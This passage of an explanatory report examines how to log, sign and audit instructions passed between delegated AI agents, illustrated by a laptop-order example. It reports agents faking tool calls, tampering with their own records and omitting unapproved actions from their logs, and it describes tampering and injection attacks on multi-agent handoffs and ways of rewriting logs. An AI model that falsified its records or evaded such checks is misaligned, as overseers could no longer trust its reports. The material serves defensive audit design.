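| Outcome | Order 4471 cancelled, with the supplier's confirmation dated Thursday 15:01 |

The original words and the derived requirements need separate fields because the requirements are an interpretation. The manager did not mention order 4471 or 17:00. If the orchestrator chose the wrong order, a log that kept only the requirements would make it look as if she had asked for that order by number.

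The record also shows a fault that someone looking only at the successful outcome would miss. The sub-agent had permission to place orders, but the handoff omitted the prohibition on placing them. The orchestrator should have included requirement 3 in the handoff or given the sub-agent permission only to cancel.

A log could also record details that would help explain an agent's behaviour. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* includes the versions of the agent, the model and the standing prompt, because any of these could change between two runs of the same task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the chain of delegation as it stood at each call. If a manager withdrew an agent's access the day after a call, someone who looked only at the current permissions might conclude that the agent had lacked access when it made the call.

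### How to record a changed instruction

If the manager writes on Wednesday at 11:00, "You can go up to £950 each," the log should record this as a second version and keep the first.

| Version | Price limit | In force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £900 | Monday 09:00 to Wednesday 11:00 |
| 2 | £950 | From Wednesday 11:00 |

If the log replaced £900 with £950, it would misrepresent what happened earlier. A sub-agent that turned down a £940 laptop on Tuesday, when the limit was still £900, would seem to have made a mistake, while one that accepted it would seem to have done nothing wrong.

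The new version should record which requirement it replaces, in this case only the price limit. A program that treated Wednesday's message as the whole instruction would drop the Friday deadline and the ban on ordering.

The log also needs to show when each agent received the change. If the sub-agent rejects a £930 laptop at 11:10 and the orchestrator doesn't pass on the new limit until 11:20, the orchestrator is responsible for the delay. Each action should therefore be logged with the version number of the instructions the agent had, which may not be the latest.

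The manager's approval changes what the agent may do, so it belongs in a record of changed authorisation. In Kuehlewind and Birkholz's example, an agent can only read a calendar until the user approves changes to it, and the record lists both permissions. An investigator who puts such records in order can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) adds the approver's identity and the text they saw. The text matters because a manager who clicked "Approve purchase?" without seeing a price has not clearly agreed to pay £950 for each laptop.

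### Why a reference must travel between companies

One company could have kept most of the records described so far. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a purchase that involves three companies. A person tells an agent, "Find me a shirt for less than $30, but do not buy it." The agent orders a shirt anyway, and the person disputes the charge.

The retailer can show that the order came through the person's account. The agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the instruction. The agent might have bought the shirt under an earlier request, or the person might have bought it without the agent. Investigators could compare the time and the price, which may be convincing for a single shirt but is less reliable if the person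 has several agents or shopping tasks under way, for the reason given in Mishra and Sharad's proof.

The retailer had no way to know about the instruction not to buy, which remained with the agent's provider. The person may have given the agent access to the account weeks earlier, and the agent could still present a valid access token, a digital pass that let it use the account and make purchases.

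Luitel proposes a task reference that the agent sends with every request and each company stores in its own record. The reference is unique to one task and contains no name or account number. The provider also signs a record that ties the reference to the person's account, the agent and the limits the person approved. At the checkout, the retailer reads those limits, finds that they don't allow a purchase, and refuses the order. If the agent passes the task to another agent, it passes on the reference and the limits too.

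The reference would have let the person show which task the charge belonged to, but it would not have stopped the purchase by itself, because a retailer could store it without checking the limits. The provider should also keep the original words, so that investigators can check whether the provider turned them into the right limits. Luitel adds that the person should see and approve the limits before the agent starts.

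Google's Agent Payments Protocol already records the limits a user approved and what each company saw. According to Luitel, it does not specify how long companies must keep those records or how anyone can retrieve them.

### Should the log include the wording?

Logs with full prompts and messages are the best evidence of what an instruction meant. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks developers to record an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including the plans it rejected.

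These logs can also contain information that nobody meant to store. *Soei* (2026) reports on five months of one developer's work with coding agents. In 16 of 45 sessions, the raw logs contained strings that looked like passwords or access keys, in a total of 1,326 records. Only 44 of those records were the developer's prompts. Another 654 were agents' messages and 628 were tool calls, because the agents repeated secrets and passed them into commands. Many of the strings may have been harmless or duplicates, since only 208 were high-confidence matches and those came from five distinct keys, but one real key can be enough for an intruder.

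Personal information creates a similar problem. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a medical agent whose mistakes could be catastrophic. Investigators must be able to audit it, but its logs may contain intimate details about patients. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a complete log becomes a valuable target for attackers.

Sharif keeps private text out of the audit record by allowing only its hash there. Anyone who still has a copy of the handoff can use the hash to confirm that the copy is genuine. But the hash can't show that the handoff left out the deadline, because the manager's message and the handoff have different hashes whether the orchestrator dropped a requirement or only shortened a sentence.

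A hash also does little to hide a short, predictable text. Someone who guesses that a message consists of "Cancel laptop order" and a four-digit number could hash all 10,000 possibilities and find the match.

A log without the wording can therefore show which agent acted and when, but not whether it did what the manager wanted. For delegated instructions, the most important texts to keep are the original message, each handoff and each approval, because comparing them shows where a requirement was lost. The agent's reasoning is less important. *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves it out because its form varies between models, it may contain private information, and the model's provider may forbid customers from storing it. The recorder instead keeps the tool call that the model proposed.

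### Sharing evidence without the private details

A company may need to send a log to someone outside, such as the developer of a faulty agent. Companies usually remove names and account numbers first. *Where the Evidence Lives* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether removing these details protects customers and whether the log is still useful afterward.

They ran 240 simulated data-processing tasks with invented customers and introduced a fault into 210 of them. In one case, a program should have returned 64 records for customer A but returned 16 for customer B. The researchers prepared several versions of each log and gave them to a diagnostic program, which tried to correct the fault. They then reran the task to see whether the output was right. Another program searched each version for the customer's identity. The table shows six of the 15 versions.

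| Version of the log | Correct output, out of 210 faulty tasks | Customer's identity exposed, out of 240 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | 210 | 240 |
| Text that looks like an identifier removed | 140 | 163 |
| Fields that hold identifiers removed | 140 | 226 |
| Metadata only | 115 | 0 |
| Identifiers replaced by comparisons | 210 | 0 |
| Identifiers replaced by pseudonyms | 210 | 0 |

Ordinary redaction removed the names that the diagnostic program needed to detect that the records belonged to the wrong customer, but it often missed the same customer's encoded email address elsewhere in the log.

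The two best versions removed the names but kept the relationship between them. One stated the result of a comparison, such as "none of these records belong to the requested customer". The other gave each customer the same pseudonym throughout a task. Xu and colleagues also tried a second diagnostic program, which they had written separately. It produced correct outputs in all 42 faulty tasks with pseudonyms, but in only 39 with comparisons. In two of the three failures, the log lacked a setting that the program needed. Anyone who replaces text with comparisons has to anticipate what an investigator will ask.

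Neither version guaranteed anonymity. An attacker who knew how many records each customer had could identify the customer in 97 of the 240 tasks, whichever of the 15 versions they saw. Removing certain counts from the version with comparisons prevented these identifications, and the original diagnostic program still corrected every fault. The researchers also designed the pseudonyms around the kinds of identifier in their test, so a real log with unexpected formats might reveal more.

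A company could describe the laptop order in the same way, telling an outside investigator that the quoted price exceeded the limit, without disclosing either figure, or that the handoff omitted requirement 1's deadline. A program can compare two prices reliably, but it is harder to judge whether "a budget of around £900" still means "no more than £900". The company should therefore keep the wording in case someone challenges the comparison.

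### Access, redaction and retention

The most practical arrangement is to keep the wording of instructions in a separate store with stricter access and link it to the main log by a record number. Sharif's draft requires this separation if developers want to keep the raw text.

Even an auditor investigating a disputed purchase needs only the messages about that purchase. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that companies limit access by role and purpose and be able to extract only the evidence a dispute requires. It also found that agent systems often keep detailed records for developers but no equivalent for the person whose account or work the agent changed. Luitel suggests a plain-language receipt, which could show the shirt buyer that the agent searched three stores and that the retailer blocked an attempted purchase.

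Neither the main log nor the separate store should ever contain passwords or access keys, since nobody needs them to work out what an instruction meant. In the *Soei* test, a filter removed them before the program saved anything, and the resulting log contained none of the patterns that appeared in the raw records. If a filter runs later, the secrets are exposed until then, and copies may already have gone to other systems. The filter could replace each key with a consistent label, similar to Xu and colleagues' pseudonyms, so that an investigator could see that two agents had used the same key.

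The identifiers need protection too. Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn that a reference shared between companies can reveal that a workflow exists, its rough size and who took part. A company could use a different reference with each service, or encrypt the reference so that only an auditor can read it. But if the retailer and the payment service can't see that their references belong to the same task, the shirt buyer depends on the auditor to connect them. Luitel prefers a shared reference that is short-lived and visible only to the companies involved.

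A company should keep the wording for as long as someone might reasonably dispute the result, which for the laptops would include the time for delivery, payment and returns. Sharif recommends keeping audit records for at least six months, or 12 months for systems that EU law classes as high-risk, but a company could delete the wording earlier than the rest of the record.

When a company has to erase personal data, Sharif's format replaces the record with a marker that keeps the record's number and time and gives the reason for the deletion. The marker can also keep a hash of the erased text. If the manager kept a copy of the instruction, she can use the hash to prove that her copy matches what the agent received. If nobody has a copy, the log can still show that she gave an instruction on Monday at 09:00, but not that the instruction prohibited an order.

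## How can a false or altered log be detected?

Anyone who controls the log of the laptop order can change it. An employee might change it to hide an overspend, and an agent might tamper with its own records, as OpenAI's agents did when they faked tool calls.

A log can be misleading because someone altered an entry later, because the entry was untrue from the start, or because an event was never logged. Hash chains and transparency logs expose alterations. Protection against untrue entries depends mainly on who writes the log, and missing entries are the hardest to detect.

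### A chain of three entries

In a hash chain, the logging program stores a fingerprint, or link, with each entry. It computes the link from the entry and the link before it. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, use this formula for logs of agents' actions:

`link(n) = Hash(entry(n) ‖ link(n−1))`

The sign ‖ means that the program joins the two texts before hashing them. A log of the laptop order might look like this, with invented four-character links in place of the usual 64 characters:

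| n | Entry | Link |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start of the log | 20d9 |
| 1 | Monday 09:00. Manager's limit: £900 each. | 7c1e |
| 2 | Wednesday 10:15. Supplier's quotation: £940 each. | b40a |
| 3 | Thursday 14:02. Order placed for 200 laptops. | 59d2 |

Suppose someone changes £940 to £900 in entry 2. A checking program recomputes the links from the top. Entry 1 still gives 7c1e. The edited entry 2 gives e83f, but the stored link is b40a, so the check fails at entry 2.

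If the forger replaces b40a with e83f, the check fails at the next entry, because entry 3 joined to e83f gives 16a7 instead of 59d2. But the forger can replace that link too, and then the whole log passes. Computing a hash takes no secret key, so anyone who controls the entire log can rewrite every later link. *Agent Flight Recorder* describes a logging system that took about 48 microseconds per entry. At that speed, a forger could rebuild 10,000 entries in about half a second.

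### Lodging a fingerprint with someone else

A rewritten log can be detected if someone outside the forger's control already has the latest link. If the manager sends 59d2 to an auditor on Thursday evening, a rewritten log that ends in 16a7 won't match. The auditor doesn't need to see any of the entries, because the last link depends on all of them.

*Agent Flight Recorder* tested tampering at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. A hash chain alone exposed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed changes to the final entry because this design stores each entry's fingerprint only in the next entry. When the testers recorded ten alternative versions of the log, each with its own consistent chain, the hash chain exposed none of them. Comparing them with fingerprints published on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls, exposed all ten.

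A fingerprint lodged outside the log protects only the entries that existed when it was lodged. Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, cut entries off the end of a 600-entry log whose last outside fingerprint covered the first 400. The log's own check passed whether 550 or 350 entries remained. An auditor with the outside fingerprint could detect the cut to 350 but not the cut to 550.

Publishing more often narrows this gap but costs more. *Agent Flight Recorder* estimates that publishing a fingerprint after every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Publishing after every ten events would raise the cost on the cheaper network to about $23. A company and its regular auditor can avoid these fees by agreeing on a timestamping service or a transparency log. A blockchain is more useful when the parties to a dispute never agreed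 on whom to trust.

### How a transparency log works

A transparency log is an append-only list that outsiders can check without downloading all of it. It arranges hashes in a tree instead of a single chain. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, established this design.

For the three laptop entries, the log first hashes each entry to get h1, h2 and h3. It then combines them in pairs until one hash, the root, remains:

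`h12 = Hash(h1 ‖ h2)`
`root3 = Hash(h12 ‖ h3)`

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. Suppose the manager has the supplier's quotation, which is entry 2, and a trusted copy of root3. She gets h1 and h3 from the log. She hashes the quotation to get h2, combines it with h1 to get h12, and combines that with h3. If the result is root3, the quotation is in the log exactly as she has it.

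These proofs stay small because doubling the number of log entries adds only one hash to each. In *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026), a proof for a log of 10,000 entries contained 14 hashes and took up 448 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Say the log adds a fourth entry on Friday, for the delivery:

`h34 = Hash(h3 ‖ h4)`
`root4 = Hash(h12 ‖ h34)`

The log sends the manager h12, h3 and h4. She combines h12 and h3 and checks that the result is root3, which she kept from Thursday. Then she uses all three values to compute root4. If both roots match, the first three entries are unchanged. If the operator had edited the quotation, h12 would be different, and the log could not supply values that produced both roots.

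The operator could still keep two logs, showing one to the manager and the other to the supplier. Each log would pass its own checks. Witnesses, which are independent organisations that sign the log's roots, guard against this. Before signing a new root, a witness asks for a consistency proof from the last root it signed. The manager and the supplier accept only roots with enough witnesses' signatures, so the operator would need dishonest witnesses to maintain both versions. The manager and the supplier could also detect the two versions by comparing their roots directly, but only if they think to do it.

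A transparency log can also return an incomplete answer. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) gives the example of a log that holds 20 records of an agent's actions but returns only ten. All ten inclusion proofs are valid, and the reader has no sign that the other records exist. To guard against this, the reader can download the whole log, query several logs that hold the same records, or use a log that signs a statement that its answer is complete.

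### Remote attestation

A transparency log keeps false entries as permanently as true ones. If the program that recorded the quotation had written £900 from the start, every proof would still succeed.

Remote attestation gives an auditor evidence of which program produced a log. Special hardware hashes the running program and signs the hash with a key that the computer's operator should be unable to extract. The auditor compares this hash with that of a published version. A match shows that the expected program produced the log, not a modified copy, such as one that leaves out purchases above £900.

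Kuehlewind and Birkholz write that attestation helps to establish whether a record is authentic, while a transparency log establishes whether it existed at the time claimed. Someone could still delete an accurate entry after an attested recorder produces it, and a transparency log could preserve an entry from a rigged recorder. A company can combine the two methods by publishing each record together with its attestation.

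Attestation can fail if an attacker steals the hardware's key or the approved program contains a bug. It also provides no information about actions that bypass the program. *Agent Flight Recorder* and Zhang both leave attestation to future work, so their measurements don't show how well it performs for agents.

### Who should write and sign the record?

A signature shows which key signed a record, so its value depends on who controls that key and what they could observe.

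| Signer | What the signer can observe | Who could sign a false record |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its own calls and the replies it receives | The agent, or anyone who controls it |
| The agent's platform | Calls made through the platform | The company that runs the platform |
| An independent gateway | Requests and replies that pass through it | The gateway's operator |
| The receiving service | Requests that reach it and what it did with them | The service |

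As in the flight-booking example, a record that only the agent controls is the weakest evidence. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that moves the signing key to the platform's kernel, a protected part of the software that the agent's code can't control. This would guard against a misbehaving agent but not a dishonest platform operator. The paper reports no measurements.

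If the company that runs the agent also runs the gateway, the gateway may not be an independent check, because the same administrator may be able to change both logs. The receiving service is usually run by a separate business, which knows whether it accepted the order but can't see the manager's instruction or any attempt that was blocked before reaching the service.

### Receipts from the receiving service

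Figuera's *Notarized Agents* proposes a protocol, Sello, in which the receiving service signs a receipt for every request. In the laptop case, that service would be the supplier's ordering system. The steps are:

1. The agent presents an access token that contains the owner's public encryption key. The token's issuer has signed it, so the agent can't swap in another key.
2. The service checks the token and carries out or refuses the request.
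3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, the result, and hashes of the input and output.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, signs the encrypted version, and publishes it in a transparency log.
5. The owner searches the log for the token's hash, verifies the proof and signature, and decrypts the receipt.

The agent and its operator never hold the service's signing key, so they can't forge a receipt. They also can't remove one from the log undetected, because the witnesses have signed roots that include it. Someone who steals the service's key could forge new receipts and backdate them. When a service cancels a stolen key, owners therefore judge each receipt by the time the log added it, not the time written inside it.

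The evaluation covers speed only. On a laptop, a service took a median of 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt, and an owner took 0.28 milliseconds to verify one. Each receipt was 467 bytes, and an owner could check 100,000 of them in about 32 seconds of processor time. Figuera used a simulated log inside the same program, so these times exclude the delay of sending receipts to a public log. A service could send the receipts after it has answered the agent.

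Figuera analyses the protocol's security informally and does not test it against attackers. A dishonest service can sign a false receipt or issue a second receipt for an old request. Receipts from other services might expose the lie, but only if the action involved those services. Even with encryption, anyone reading the log can see which service signed each receipt.

The biggest practical obstacle is that services have to agree to issue signed receipts. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero and sees little reason for a service to volunteer. Regulators could require receipts, or payment companies could make them a condition of settlement. Until then, a purchasing manager could ask for them in her contracts with suppliers, though a small customer may lack the bargaining power.

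### Records made on the agent's own computer

Zhou's CATP puts the recorder on the computer where the agent runs. Before the coding agents Claude Code and Codex use a tool, they call a monitoring program. The program checks the proposed action against a policy, writes the decision to a hash chain, and only then answers "allow" or "deny". It can later issue a signed receipt for the entry. In eight scripted runs on the real products, all four denied actions were blocked and all four allowed actions went ahead.

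Unlike Sello, CATP can prove that an action was blocked. If the monitor blocks a laptop order, CATP records the refusal, while the supplier never receives a request and so has nothing to sign. For an allowed order, a CATP receipt shows only that the monitor gave permission, so the supplier's receipt is better evidence that the order arrived. Anyone who controls the computer or CATP's signing key could produce false records, whereas Sello is designed to withstand tampering by an agent's operator.

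Zhou's tests also show that a receipt can be false even when its signature is valid. He created receipts that contradicted the log entries they referred to and signed them with a valid key. The checking program initially accepted five of these contradictions, including a wrong decision and a wrong tool name, because it verified the signature and the log without comparing all the receipt's contents with the log entry. In the laptop case, a receipt could have marked an order as "allowed" when the log recorded it as refused. Once Zhou added the missing comparisons, the program rejected all five.

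CATP's connection to Codex had another fault that no later check could repair. It joined the parts of a command with spaces before hashing it, so a command with the single argument "a b" had the same hash as one with two arguments, "a" and "b", although the two commands produced different output. Zhou found this with artificial inputs and did not show that an attacker could exploit it. Even so, a recorder needs to hash the request in its original form or keep every distinction that affects what the request does.

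Zhang's *Right to History* addresses people who run agents on their own computers and have no provider to keep a log for them. His program, PunkGo, is the only one allowed to write to the log, which it organises as a tree of hashes. In one test, Zhang bypassed PunkGo and edited the third of five entries directly in storage. The entry no longer matched its stored hash, and its inclusion proof failed against the tree's original root hash.

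That check works only if someone still has the original root. A person with full control of the computer could stop PunkGo, edit the entry and rebuild the tree. Zhang explicitly excludes such an attacker. This is a serious limitation if the computer's owner wants to use the log as evidence against someone else, since the owner is best placed to rewrite it. Publishing the roots would help.

PunkGo also relies on the agent to report commands honestly. The agent runs a command itself and then submits the result, and PunkGo checks the report's format but not its accuracy. Unlike CATP, PunkGo keeps no record of actions that it refuses for exceeding the agent's permissions. In a test with 20 actions, the log contained the 15 permitted ones but not the five refusals. A manager reading such a log would not learn that an agent had repeatedly tried to order laptops without permission.

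### What the protection costs

The four systems report very different overheads, partly because they measured different work.

| System | Work measured | Median time per action | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Flight Recorder* | Recording and chaining an event | 0.05 ms | 512 bytes per event |
| Sello | Creating a receipt | 0.45 ms | 467 bytes per receipt |
| PunkGo | Checking and recording an action | 0.7 to 1.3 ms | 448 bytes per proof, at 10,000 entries |
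| CATP | Checking a policy and saving the decision to disk | 85 ms | 977 bytes per receipt |

Starting the monitoring program before every tool call takes about 143 milliseconds, and CATP adds another 85. Part of the extra time is spent making sure the entry is safely on disk before the action can proceed. None of the figures includes waiting for a public log or blockchain.

An 85-millisecond delay makes no difference to a laptop order due on Friday, but repeated over an agent's 1,000 consecutive tool calls, it adds almost a minute and a half.

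### A definition of agent non-repudiation

Non-repudiation means that someone who has taken an action can't credibly deny it afterwards. Keita and Homan define it for agents using a rule, D, that specifies which actions a log must cover. D might select every tool call, or only purchases and cancellations.

A system provides agent non-repudiation with respect to D if, for every executed action x with D(x) = 1, the log contains an entry that ties together:

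- the identity of the agent that performed x;
- the inputs and outputs observed at the time;
- the position of x in the order of the session.

If anyone, including the agent or its operator, denies or alters an entry after the session, a verifier must reject the log and locate the altered entry. When several agents work at once, the log must attribute each action to the right agent and record only the order that actually existed between their actions.

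The guarantee applies only to what D covers. If D covers calls to the ordering system but not emails, an agent could email the supplier to order 200 laptops and the log would still satisfy the definition.

For completeness, Keita and Homan also require that no action selected by D can take effect until its entry is in the log. Telling an agent to record its own actions doesn't meet this requirement, because the agent could act and skip the entry. Their system, K-Veritas, records each selected action before the tool runs, and an outside server signs the log. They concede that someone who controls the operating system could defeat the system.

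Even a system that meets the definition does not prove what the manager meant. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes proof that a key signed something, which existing methods can supply, from proof that a person intended the particular result. The second remains an open problem because the model's reasoning, which connects the approved task to the final action, leaves no cryptographic record.

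### Events that nobody recorded

Suppose an auditor has to decide whether the manager approved every laptop order that an agent placed in March. The agent's log shows two orders, both approved. The log would look the same if the agent had also placed a third order without approval and left it out.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves this. A decision rule that reads only the agent's log must give the same answer whether or not there was a third order, so either "yes" or "no" would be wrong in one of the two cases. A rule that never gives a wrong answer must therefore leave the question undecided. Signatures, hash chains and outside fingerprints don't change this, because they protect the entries that the agent submitted, and the missing order was never among them.

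Zhao cites an experiment that had the same result in practice. Researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the records kept by an agent's own software. The software's hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

The proof assumes that the auditor has no independent record that would reveal the extra order. Three kinds of safeguard try to supply one.

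**Sequence numbers.** *HANSARD* (2026) proposes separate recorders at five points: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages between agents, changes to memory, and delegations. Each recorder numbers the events on its channel. If an auditor finds tool calls 17 and 19 but not 18, an entry is missing. The recorder has to assign the numbers, since an agent that numbered its own entries could omit an instruction without leaving a gap. Numbering also doesn't reveal that someone has cut off the end of a log, unless another party knows the last number assigned.

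An auditor can compare the agent's log with one that someone else keeps. In a worked example by Zhao, an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three external emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway lists four. The comparison doesn't show why the numbers differ. The agent may have sent the extra email by an unrecorded route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor needs another record, such as one showing which program connected to the gateway, before blaming the agent.

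Disproving a claim of full compliance takes much less evidence than supporting it. An auditor can show a violation with one order that definitely came from the agent and a complete list of approvals that doesn't include it. To show that there were no violations, the auditor needs independent records that would have revealed every order.

Receipts from suppliers are counterpart records too, but a lack of receipts could mean either that the agent did nothing or that it used services that don't issue them. Figuera suggests that selected services could publish a regular signal even when the agent is idle, so that a missing signal would be suspicious. He has not built this, and notes that an operator might also block the signals.

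A compulsory gateway can write a log entry before it lets an action through. CATP does this, and its monitor blocked the action when Zhou made the log unwritable. The monitor also kept all 20 entries when 20 requests arrived at once.

An entry written before an action shows that the gateway allowed it, not that it succeeded, so the gateway should write another entry when the result comes back. Zhou found that this second entry can be missing. In one run, Codex edited a file but never notified the monitor that it had finished, so the log contained only the permission.

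A gateway is compulsory only if the agent has no way around it. For the laptop order, the company could keep the ordering system's password in the gateway and never give it to the agent. The agent might still be able to order by emailing the supplier, so the company would have to route email through the gateway too, or get the supplier to agree to accept orders only through the ordering system.

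## Does signing an instruction protect it through a chain of agents?

A gateway that controls every laptop order still needs the right limits to enforce. If the purchasing manager's limits reach it through several agents, an agent could change a £900 limit to £950, by accident or because an attacker interfered. A signature lets the gateway detect any change made after signing, but it can't correct a limit that was already wrong when it was signed or make an agent obey.

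*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much protection signing adds. It tested signed manifests, which are lists of an instruction's requirements that a program signs so it can detect later changes.

### How a signed manifest works

1. The orchestrator, the only agent that reads the full request, copies out each requirement word for word and writes a matching rule that code can check. For "no more than £900 each", the rule would be that the unit price is at most 900.
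2. Ordinary code removes any item whose quotation doesn't appear in the request or whose rule is malformed. It then adds a task identifier and signs the list.
3. Code checks the signature when the list arrives. If the check fails, the system stops before any sub-agent starts work.
4. The sub-agents propose their parts of the decision, and another agent, the merger, combines them.
5. Code tests the combined decision against every rule. If the decision breaks one, the merger gets one chance to correct it. If it fails again, the system refuses to act.

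No model receives the signing key, so an agent that alters the list can't sign the new version. The rules compare whole numbers and can combine those comparisons with "and", "or", "not" and "if". A price limit fits this format easily, but an instruction like "find a reliable supplier" does not.

The sub-agents and the merger all receive the orchestrator's signed list. If an agent further down the chain wrote and signed a new list for its own sub-agent, the signature would be valid even if the new list omitted the ban on ordering. The original list therefore has to accompany any rewritten instructions.

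### What signing prevented

Chen and colleagues wrote 48 artificial requests about IT access, finance approvals and new vendors. Each had three settings to decide, two requirements, and preferences that would lead an agent to break one of the requirements if the agent lost sight of it. The researchers fixed their main hypotheses before running any model.

The experiment compared six kinds of handoff under five conditions, in 1,440 runs with Qwen3-8B. In one condition nobody interfered, and in another an agent shortened the handoff. In the other three, an attacker changed a requirement in transit, gave a sub-agent a false revision of it, or told the merger that the requirement was optional. The table shows how often the system carried out a decision that broke a requirement.

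| Handoff | No interference | Shortened | Changed in transit | Sub-agent misled | Merger misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 62.5% | 75.0% | 91.7% | 75.0% | 60.4% |
| Structured text | 56.2% | 56.2% | 91.7% | 64.6% | 52.1% |
| Structured text with a model as checker | 18.8% | 16.7% | 52.1% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Unsigned list with a code check | 14.6% | 14.6% | 79.2% | 14.6% | 12.5% |
| Signed list with a code check | 14.6% | 14.6% | 0% | 14.6% | 12.5% |
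| Signed list written without errors | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across the three attacks, unsafe decisions fell from 69.4% with structured text to 9.0% with signed lists. Signing accounts for only part of that drop, because signed and unsigned lists had the same results in every condition except tampering in transit. The rest came from checking the final decision in code.

Tampering worked on the unsigned list because the code enforced the altered rule, but when the list was signed, the code rejected the altered version on arrival. This result follows from the cryptography, so it mainly confirms that the system worked as designed. It also held for two other models. With structured text, tampering led to unsafe decisions in 83.3% of runs for gpt-oss-20b and 100% for gemma-4-12b. With signed lists, it led to none for either model.

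In these runs, the program used one secret key for both signing and checking, so an outside company that could check a list could also have forged one. The researchers later replayed 832 checks with public-key signatures, which avoid this problem. Every verdict was the same, including the rejection of all 171 altered lists.

### The cost in useful work

The system can use a signature to detect a forged list but not to recover the original, so it has to stop. When the attacker changed a requirement in transit, Qwen3-8B with signed lists refused to act in 97.9% of runs and completed no task correctly. An attacker who can alter messages can therefore still stop the work, but for a £180,000 order, a refusal that the manager can sort out is much better than a wrong purchase.

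Signed lists also had a cost when nobody interfered, and it differed by model.

| Model | Correct decisions, structured text | Correct decisions, signed list | Unsafe decisions, structured text | Unsafe decisions, signed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 43.8% | 43.8% | 56.2% | 14.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.2% | 63.9% | 2.8% | 11.1% |
| gemma-4-12b | 91.7% | 77.8% | 8.3% | 16.7% |

Qwen3-8B made many mistakes with structured text, and the code check turned most of them into refusals without increasing the number of correct decisions. The other two models were already reliable with structured text, so they had little to gain from the check. gpt-oss-20b produced no usable list in eight of its 36 tasks, and when it did produce one, the code sometimes enforced a rule the model had written incorrectly. Unsafe decisions increased slightly for both of these already reliable models, which could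 be due to chance, but gpt-oss-20b also lost a substantial amount of useful work.

These are small models working on short, artificial requests. Chen and colleagues also tried OpenAI's low-cost GPT-5.6-luna on 12 tasks and found a similar pattern, but they did not test a leading model. A stronger model would probably write more accurate lists, but it would also make fewer mistakes without them, so protection from tampering would remain the main reason to sign.

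Signing makes accidental loss at a handoff visible, because the code refuses the altered instruction, but it also causes the code to refuse harmless rewording such as a faithful summary. In the test with a shortened handoff, the code rejected only 2.1% of signed lists. However, the summarising agent had been told to keep the list's format, and a more aggressive summariser would probably cause more rejections.

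### Should code or a language model check the decision?

In the runs with signed lists, Chen and colleagues also had a language model judge each first decision. The model received the same list and decision as the code, and its verdict had no effect on the run, so the two sets of verdicts can be compared directly.

When an attacker misled a sub-agent or the merger, Qwen3-8B's first decision broke a requirement in 61 runs. The code caught 48 of these and the checking model caught 36. Of the 28 correct first decisions in runs without an attack, the checking model wrongly flagged 12 more than the code did. A stronger checking model or a better prompt might narrow the gap. The other two models made only 4 and 11 unsafe first decisions, too few for a useful comparison.

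The code still missed 13 unsafe decisions. It applies each rule exactly, so it can miss a violation only if the list omits the requirement or states it wrongly. The language model depended on the handoff too. When it decided whether to approve decisions based on structured text that an attacker had altered, 52.1% of runs with Qwen3-8B, 83.3% with gpt-oss-20b and 94.4% with gemma-4-12b still ended in an unsafe decision. Neither kind of checker can be expected to notice a changed requirement if it never sees the original.

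Checking with code is also faster and uses fewer tokens. Code tests a decision in microseconds. An unsigned list with a code check used 1.18 times as many tokens as structured text alone, compared with 1.51 times when a model was added as the deciding checker. Code is therefore the better choice for a price limit or a ban on ordering. A model could still help with requirements that don't fit a simple rule, such as choosing a reliable supplier.

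### What if the list is wrong before the program signs it?

If the orchestrator writes £950 in the list instead of £900, the signature protects the wrong amount, and every later agent receives a validly signed list containing that error.

Such mistakes were common in the experiment even without an attacker. Only 80.9% of Qwen3-8B's lists included the requirement that the researchers were tracking. Of 139 items that passed the quotation check, 54 quoted the source accurately but recorded a preference as a requirement. When the researchers supplied a correct list, unsafe decisions fell to zero in every condition, and correct decisions without interference rose from 43.8% to 60.4%.

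The orchestrator can also quote an instruction exactly but derive the wrong rule from it. If the £900 limit was meant to include VAT and the orchestrator takes it to exclude VAT, buying a laptop that costs £1,080 with VAT will pass both the signature check and the test of the final decision.

Chen and colleagues then attacked this step by adding one misleading line to the text the orchestrator read. The quotation check didn't solve the problem, because a quotation from the added line did appear in the text. All 129 signed lists from these runs had valid signatures. Unsafe decisions rose sharply for every model, and each unsafe decision followed from a list that was wrong before it was signed.

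The researchers proposed a further check that runs just before signing. It looks for sentences in the request that contain words such as "must" or "never", and refuses to sign if the list doesn't cover all of them. It also rejects preferences listed as requirements and exceptions that have become separated from their rules. They applied it to the recorded runs, with these results:

| Model | Unsafe, no attack | Unsafe, attack before signing | Unsafe, same attack with the check | Harmless requests refused by the check |
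|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% | 0% | 45.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% | 0% | 11.1% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% | 0% | 22.2% |

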